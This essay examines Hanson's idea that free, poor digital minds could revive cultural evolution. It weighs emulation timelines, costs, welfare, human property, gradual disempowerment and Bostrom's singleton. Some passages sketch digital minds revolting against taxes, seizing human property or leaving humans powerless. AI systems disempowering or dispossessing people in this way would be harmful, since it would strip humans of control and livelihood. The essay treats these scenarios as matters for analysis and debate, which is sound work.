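In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and found food. Its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming were routines already programmed into the virtual body, and that the brain model only switched them on and off.

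Neuroscientists at the University of Washington made the same point in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body and trained the software between them until the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the walking could hardly show that the model had captured a fly's brain. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have helped produce the walking. The reviewers also wanted to see whether random wiring would have worked as well.

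Hanson advises Eon Systems, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. He reposted a comment by another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish could take three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He allows for 20 to 50 years of error in the human date, which extends his range to the late 2090s. His central guess is about half a century before Hanson's deadline, and the end of his range is just before it.

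The first human emulation may also fall short of an em. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic mind without anyone's memories or personality. Such a mind could still serve Hanson's purpose if it could learn a trade once and pass the training on to its copies. But today's brain models mostly keep their connections fixed, so they cannot learn or form new memories.

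### If AI comes first

Forecasts for human-level AI differ by more than half a century. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, forecasts it within 20 years and probably within five to ten. Barnett gives a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, which implies at least roughly the same chance of human-level AI by then. Hanson thought reaching it by his deadline would be "quite a challenge", and in August 2024 he wrote that we would most likely miss it. A reader replied that seventy years is a very long time, and that today's AIs already resemble human intelligence in some ways, although they lack bodies and long-term learning.

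Most of these dates fall well before the deadline. AI that arrived in 2046 would be fifty years early. To miss the deadline, AI would have to stall for decades just short of replacing human workers. That could happen if the last few abilities prove very hard to build, but progress so far gives more reason to expect success from AI than from brain emulation. AI agents already do some programming tasks more cheaply than people, while the best emulations cannot yet reproduce a fly's brain.

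Human-level AI could in turn speed up emulation, though the essay and Schons differ on how much. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the work dramatically, because technicians must still fix, slice and stain brain tissue, and the chemical processes limit how fast they can work. The essay estimates that even with AI well beyond human level and as much money as needed, growing test neurons, trying the method on mice and scanning a human brain would take at least six months, and more likely over a year. Its author, who wrote the essay with the help of an AI model, calls the supporting estimates rough.

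On those estimates, early ems would cost far more than human workers. One em would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its neural connections in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour to run. Eon Systems' *Announcement* (2026) promises uploads fast enough to keep up with AI, but the essay's forecast is at most about five times human speed at first. Work that takes a human an hour would then cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. If hardware prices halved every two years, ems would cost the same as that professional after 11 to 15 years.

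By then AI would be cheaper still. The essay argues that purpose-built AI will always do mental work more cheaply than a copied brain (an em), because the brain evolved for a body and uses much of its capacity for other things. Researchers might greatly cut the cost by training a smaller network to imitate an em, but the author doubts that the imitation would stay faithful over months or years, as memories and beliefs changed.

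If this is right, ems could not support themselves by working in an economy with human-level AI, because competition with AI would push the price of their work below the cost of their hardware. The few that existed would be historical figures, beloved relatives or very rich people who wanted to go on living, and they would live on savings, investments or gifts. There could be many of them only if somebody paid for them. They would not be poor in the sense that Hanson needs, and their customs could be as wasteful as their patrons allowed.

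Ems would matter more if governments stopped AI before it reached human level but allowed work on emulation to continue. The essay estimates about a 1 percent chance that the world agrees to such a halt and ems also turn out to be useful for safety. Otherwise, AIs would have to replace ems in Hanson's argument. The economics of copying would still apply, but AIs from a few companies might bring less cultural variety than ems.

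This makes it surprising that Hanson judged ems likelier than other AI to restart cultural evolution. He could still be right if people freed ems but not AIs. One reader predicted that ems would have parents and grandchildren to campaign for their rights, and that AIs would not. But freedom alone would not give ems work, so Hanson's view also depends on AI remaining worse than ems at many jobs.

### The odds and the polls

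In December 2024 Hanson estimated the chances of the main outcomes. He thought there was about a 15 percent chance that he was wrong about culture and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. He compared his other estimates with polls he had run and gave the differences as multiples. The poll figures below are calculated from those multiples.

| How culture becomes adaptive again | Hanson | Poll median |
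|---|---|---|
| Amish and similar groups replace our civilization | 25% | 0.8% |
| Free, poor digital minds | 17% | 5% |
| Governments deliberately pursue a sacred long-term goal | 14% | 0.07% |

Poll respondents rated digital minds well ahead of the other two routes, and Hanson told readers who trust the polls more than him that AI looks like the best bet. His estimates roughly matched the poll results on less likely possibilities, such as a 3 to 4 percent chance that severe war brings back strong selection.

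The low medians partly reflect how Hanson asked the questions. As he explained on Overcoming Bias, he ran 22 polls about conditional chances, such as the chance of one specific outcome if a broader one happens. He fitted a lognormal curve (a bell curve for the logarithms) to the answers and took its median. He then combined the results along a tree of possibilities to get overall chances. Differences multiply at each step of such a tree, so if a scenario required three steps and respondents gave each a sixth of Hanson's chance, their overall figure would be 1/216 of his.

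Respondents also seemed doubtful of any particular scenario, so they put most of the weight on "something else". Hanson regretted not asking directly about a return of strong cultural evolution. An earlier set of polls, published on 25 October 2024, asked people to compare 16 scenarios by likelihood, desirability and ease of influence. Its results were quite different, and Hanson admitted that this calls both sets into question. People who answer a blogger's polls are also not a representative sample, and few could have had much practice at forecasting what happens to civilizations. The polls show that Hanson had not persuaded many respondents of his particular scenarios, but they provide little evidence of what will happen.

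Digital minds did much worse in another poll. For *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, Hanson asked people to compare eight ways of improving the conditions for cultural evolution by how desirable, helpful, easy and likely each was. "Malthusian AI" came clearly last in the total. The top two were letting capitalism run all cultural choices and dividing the world into dozens of insular cultures. Hanson was somewhat surprised, since people often tell him not to worry because AI will fix everything.

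The total also counts how much respondents disliked the scenario, so a bad total does not mean they thought it especially unlikely. But ranking the eight scenarios by helpfulness alone gives the same order, so respondents also thought poor, competing AIs would help culture less than any other option, including war. They may have doubted that AIs would fix human culture at all, or let their dislike affect their other answers, but the poll cannot separate these explanations.

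In August 2024 Hanson called digital minds the most likely fix, comparing only ways for the present civilization to reform itself. In December he still ranked them first among those, at 17 percent against 14 percent for deliberate policy. He gave the Amish route better odds than either, but this is consistent with his August statement because the Amish would replace the present civilization rather than reform it.

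The 17 percent is the chance that digital minds arrive in time multiplied by the chance that they are then free and poor enough to restart cultural evolution. Hanson thought they would probably miss the deadline, so he presumably put the first chance below 50 percent, which means the second is above 34 percent. If the second chance stayed the same but AI had a 90 percent chance of arriving in time, the route's chance of success would be 31 percent or more. The Amish route would become less likely, because it depends on AI being late. But Hanson's second figure may be too high for AI that arrives soon, since a few companies would probably own it and governments would have had little time to consider letting it act independently.

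## Whether the outcome would be good, and for whom

If AI does arrive in time and governments let it multiply, compete and choose its own customs, Hanson's problem would be solved only in the sense that some cultures would last. The digital minds might be miserable, biological humans might lose everything they own, or everybody might be content in a world that had lost most of what people now care about. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, Ada's copies could enjoy drafting contracts while her human neighbors lost their homes, or both could prosper in a world without music.

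### Lives at subsistence

Hanson's critics often see little value in life at subsistence level. He answers that nearly all animals have lived that way, as did nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, so these critics must also see little value in their ancestors' lives.

This shows that the critics have to be consistent, which they could be by taking a low view of the past. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, the notes for a graduate course in economic history, calls life for most people between 5000 BC and 1500 "truly nasty, brutish, and short". People who gave up foraging for farming became shorter, sicker and more unequal.

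Poverty may come even without digital minds. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson's argument that if enough people can choose how many children to have, a large share of humanity will eventually inherit a desire to double their numbers every century. He thinks the economy cannot keep doubling that fast, so incomes must fall to subsistence. If he is right, digital minds would only make poverty come sooner, though perhaps by thousands of years.

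An em's poverty would differ from a peasant's. *The Logic of the Malthusian* defines subsistence income as the income at which birth rates equal death rates, regardless of how people feel. If a new disease killed more people at every level of income, subsistence income would rise and nobody would be better off. Similarly, a cheerful digital mind may cost no more to run than a sad one.

Whether poor ems would be cheerful is uncertain. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists considerations on both sides. Employers would probably choose people who like working, and injuries would no longer make anyone unhappy. But competition would preserve happiness only if happy minds did better work. Cheap luxury might not help. One commenter argued that ems who ignored it and thought only about their jobs would outcompete the rest. Another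 commenter, evidently Hanson, answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

### What a mind's approval shows

In 1994 Hanson argued that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the point of view of the ems who copied themselves most. Their choice would show that they preferred many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. But the copy bears the consequences of a choice the original made. In the story of the contract lawyer, the original kept her job and her spouse, while the copy started out in debt. The copy would agree with the decision at first, since she would have the same mind, but she might disagree after a year of work.

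Selection also makes it hard to judge ems' lives by what they say about them. If only ten of a thousand volunteers would find life worth living on $2.10 an hour, and investors copied those ten, almost every em would soon say she was glad to exist. A survey would find this whether or not their lives were good, because investors didn't copy the people who would have answered differently.

Such a survey would reveal little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 90 percent of ordinary people with good lives say they are glad to be alive, and 30 percent of those with bad lives say the same. Hearing a person say it then triples the odds that her life is good. If 99 percent of selected minds with good lives say it, and 95 percent of those with bad lives do too, hearing it raises the odds by only 4 percent.

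None of this shows that the ten volunteers are wrong about their lives. Some people enjoy hard work, and an em copied from such a person should inherit the enjoyment along with the opinion. An AI's praise of its situation is weaker evidence, because a developer could train it to give that praise without knowing whether it felt anything. The book discussed in *Superintelligence 18* warns that AIs could live much like slaves and that employers might select them for liking it. Laws that relied on consent would not protect a mind made to accept any treatment.

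With so many minds, mistakes about their welfare can do great harm. If zero marks a life just barely worth living, ten trillion minds with an average welfare of 1 have ten times the total welfare of ten billion people with an average of 100, but only a hundredth of the average. If the minds' average is −1 instead, the total is worse than if nobody existed.

Hanson seems to care about total welfare. When a commenter promised abundance for everyone, Hanson replied that this would require strict limits on population growth, and so would mean the worst possible poverty for those who do not yet exist. People who think no one can be harmed by never existing will not accept this argument.

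Another commenter suggested a compromise in which all copies of one person would share one vote and one basic income. A clan of copies that grew too large would then impoverish only itself. But most minds might still be poor, because most would belong to the largest clans. If ten clans each received $1 million a year, and nine had one member while the tenth had 10,000, then 99.9 percent of the minds would live on $100 a year.

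### Humans as owners

Hanson expects biological humans to live on what they own. In 1994 he reasoned that ems would make people's training less valuable but increase total wealth, including land, company shares and the ems' own earning power. He thought a person with a mix of all these, including shares in firms that lend to ems, could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to buy mutual funds and real estate and to look for ways to sell part of their future wages or, failing that, to save more.

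The gains could be enormous for people with something to invest, but someone who had only a job would have nothing. In Hanson's 1998 model, output grows by 45 percent a year, compounded continuously. If $10,000 of shares kept pace with that growth, they would be worth about $900,000 after ten years.

Hanson foresaw this problem. He noted that tax laws encourage people to put their savings into a house, and that people who fail to spread their investments may later demand that politicians rescue them. He still preferred taxing ems and compensating the losers to delaying ems, though he admitted that the losers would be hard to identify and that political systems often fail to find such deals. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might provoke the ems to revolt, but did not say what level of taxation would do so.

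Bostrom's book describes a bleaker possibility, in which most humans are idle investors scraping by on their savings. *Superintelligence 18* considers this unlikely. It argues that humans should do quite well if they own some capital, avoid having much of it stolen and do not multiply too quickly, though theft is the hardest of these risks to rule out.

### Why the strong might respect the weak

One of Hanson's readers asked why digital minds that dominated the world would not exterminate us. The reader argued that a highly adaptive culture would not leave weak people with resources it could easily take.

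Hanson finds the fear of extermination inexplicable. In 1994 he asked readers to imagine short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people could do this, but they have reasons not to, because the killing might spread to other groups, such as blond people, and some of their closest friends are tall. He argued that violence is more common between groups that lead separate lives, such as neighboring nations, or slaves and their masters. He therefore wanted ems to live, work and borrow alongside everyone else, and opposed banishing them to space or treating them as property. A defender of Hanson adds that AIs may never act as a single group, just as clever people have never united against everyone else.

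This is a reasonable account of the early years, when humans and ems would share employers and courts. Later, the difference in speed would separate them. Ems running a thousand times faster than humans would go through a thousand years of politics in one human year. If they had only a 0.1 percent chance of abolishing human property in each of their own years, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting one human year. For human property to have an even chance of lasting fifty human years, the risk would have to be about one in 72,000 per em year.

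Under Hanson's proposal, competition would also test the custom of respecting human owners. If humans received a tenth of a society's output and spent it, a rival society that seized their holdings could invest that tenth and grow faster. The seizure might lose more than it gained if other investors feared they were next. But em investors might feel safe if they saw humans as a separate group. Humans who reinvested most of their income would be less tempting targets, though they would also benefit less from their wealth.

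### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humans could lose control of their civilization without any attack, which they call "gradual disempowerment". The economy and the state now serve people reasonably well, largely because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Ideas also need human minds to spread. As machines become better at all these roles, institutions lose their reasons to look after humans. Nobody has to plan this, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it.

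A defender of the argument told Wilbin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration", which arose because states with free, educated citizens competed better. He expects governments to see unemployed citizens as "meddlesome parasites" once machines do the work and the fighting. If everyone depended on a basic income, politics would become a struggle over how to divide a fixed amount of wealth. He gives a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

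He also worries that culture will evolve among machines in ways that are bad for people. Ideas that now need people to spread them would instead succeed by spreading between machines. Hanson relies on the same process to make culture adaptive again. Both could be right about how it works, because a culture among digital minds can thrive whether or not it benefits humans.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials, but doubts that all humans would lose it. If AIs do what their owners want, the few dozen people in charge of the leading companies and countries have little reason to keep competing if it would leave them all powerless. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to hand over more and more power to AIs anyway, and doubts that humans would survive for long afterwards.

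The objection is strongest if AIs stay obedient. Hanson wants to free them, which would take away the owners' control and leave humans to rely on property law. Even his mutual funds might offer limited protection, because clans of digital minds could keep full ownership of their most profitable firms, which could make it hard to buy a share of the whole economy.

### The mindless outsourcers

The future could go badly wrong even if digital minds felt no pain and humans kept their property. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines ems who begin to outsource parts of their own thinking. One stops doing arithmetic because a specialized program does it more cheaply. Next she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to make her personal decisions. Ems who insist on thinking for themselves lose out to more efficient rivals.

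Eventually there may be nothing left but modules trading with one another, none of them conscious. Their economy could be rich and inventive with nobody there to enjoy it. Bostrom compares such networks with companies, which can be very complex without feeling anything, and which people close down without guilt. He does not mind machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious.

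He allows that human-sized minds might remain the most efficient kind, perhaps because a language module works well only with the executive it was trained with, but he sees no strong reason to count on it. Hanson's 1994 essay offers little reassurance, because it says the em era would end once people learned to merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that anything after that is hard to predict.

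### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal" of some economic measure. Humor, love, games and art disappear because they no longer help anyone multiply. Hanson expects leisure to survive competition if it raises productivity enough to make up for the time it takes, but leisure that restores a worker's energy need not include friendship or music.

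Bostrom doubts that art would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves do not need mates. An auditor could also inspect a mind's abilities directly, just as a lender today checks bank statements rather than the borrower's watch. Display can also be pure waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth to outdo one another.

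Bostrom argues against the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so until now, but he does not claim that either scenario will happen. He points out that even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, everyone able to look back would live on a planet where it survived and would see a long record of progress. The record is therefore poor evidence that evolution tends to go well, though it is not evidence that it will go badly.

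### The singleton

Bostrom's remedy is to change which minds succeed. Society could tax outsourcing and subsidize conscious minds that value things for their own sake. Checking every copy for errors would not be enough, because minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Private generosity would probably fall short too, because even if a million people all wanted such conscious minds to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay.

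A country that paid for these subsidies alone would fall behind. Suppose two countries start out equal, and the subsidies cut one country's annual growth from 45 to 40 percent. After fifty years, that country would produce less than 15 percent of their combined output. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, since it would have no rivals. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people enforced on one another. He concedes that a singleton might also make oppression global and permanent.

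Hanson fears that central control would entrench cultural drift. The founders of a singleton would probably take their values from the world culture he thinks is failing, and they would have no rival societies to show them their mistakes. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, mentions Hanson's worry that a world government might decay for lack of competition, as old firms and legal systems seem to. Assadi also quotes Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind any rival.

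### Descendants with different values

In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, Hanson extends his comparison of digital minds with children, saying that parents should study their children's lives closely before disowning them. Foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised those of industrial societies, yet he thinks we would have advised both to look more carefully before rejecting their descendants. If people still want to disown digital minds after studying their lives closely, he cannot confidently say they would be wrong.

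A critic has pointed out that any descendants would be glad to have their own values, even descendants who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible. So our being glad that the ancient Greeks did not force their values on us does not show that the change was good. A better test is whether the Greeks would have approved after hearing our reasons. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and he would then have welcomed its abolition. But Hanson thinks competition and chance have changed values far more than reasoning has, which gives us less reason to trust the results.

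This is a strong objection to treating change as good in itself. Hanson can reply that refusing his proposal would not preserve our values either, because human culture would keep drifting in directions we would not endorse. The disagreement is then about which kind of unchosen change to accept, or whether to try to control change. The reader who imagined a housekeeping AI inheriting the future argued that the kind of change matters a great deal, because a prehistoric hunter visiting a modern city would be baffled by most of it but would still find families, love and beauty, which he would not find in the AI's empty houses.

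### Would anyone choose this future?

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than foragers could, so they usually won fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but no one could choose for humanity as a whole.

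He sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders, which would let a society ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders, for example, kept foraging for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them. If all three are absent, Assadi thinks an evolutionary future is hard to avoid, which gives a lower limit on its probability:

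P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

He does not fill in the numbers. With illustrative values of 70, 80 and 70 percent, the limit is 39 percent. Three equal values would each have to be about 37 percent to bring the limit down to 5 percent. These figures assume that humanity does not go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI first.

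Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. He argues only that success in competition and moral worth are different properties, so most of the possible value could go unrealized even if the two are loosely linked. Hanson's proposal does not fit this argument neatly, because Assadi excludes competition that somebody sets up on purpose. If voters freed digital minds to restart cultural evolution, they would have chosen the process but not its result.

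### Against locking values in

Vallinder argues for caution about choosing an outcome because nearly every past era held some values that now seem defective or horrifying, and later generations will probably think the same of ours. He suggests locking in only features that prevent worse things from becoming permanent, such as free speech, fairly free migration, and rules that stop any one country from dominating the world.

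Migration could make cultural selection gentler, because bad customs would lose followers when people left, without anyone starving or going to war. This could suit digital minds, who could move easily if they were legally free to leave. But migration favors the customs migrants like. If investors had already selected minds that love drudgery, few would leave a society that offered nothing else.

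An authority that only kept the peace and protected the right to leave would be a very limited singleton. It could prevent conquest and still leave room for many cultures, which Hanson wants. But it would weaken selection by war and ruin, and it might not stop Bostrom's outsourcers, who win by being cheaper rather than by attacking anyone.

### Facts and values

Each of these disputes has a factual part and a part that no evidence could settle.

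| Dispute | Facts that would help | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Would poor digital minds live well? | Whether they feel anything, and whether contented minds work better | Whether a huge number of modest lives is better than a few excellent ones |
| Would humans keep their property? | Whether fast, powerful minds go on enforcing old claims | How much risk to living people the gains of future minds can justify |
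| Would what we value survive? | Whether consciousness, play and friendship help minds compete | Whether to protect values that our descendants might reject |
| Should a singleton steer evolution? | Whether it would decay or become oppressive | Whether unchosen change is worse than change chosen by a ruler |

Evidence alone could lead some people to change sides. If play turned out to make minds more productive, Bostrom would have less reason to want a singleton. If fast digital minds kept seizing the property of slower ones, Hanson's advice to live on investments would look reckless.

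Hanson and Bostrom judge the same outcome differently. In 1994 Hanson told readers who did not want to be copied to get used to "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage", with a shrinking share of the world's people and wealth. Bostrom calls it a disaster if the minds he values survive, perhaps without falling in number, but control an ever smaller share of the world's resources, because the rest could have supported more worthwhile lives.
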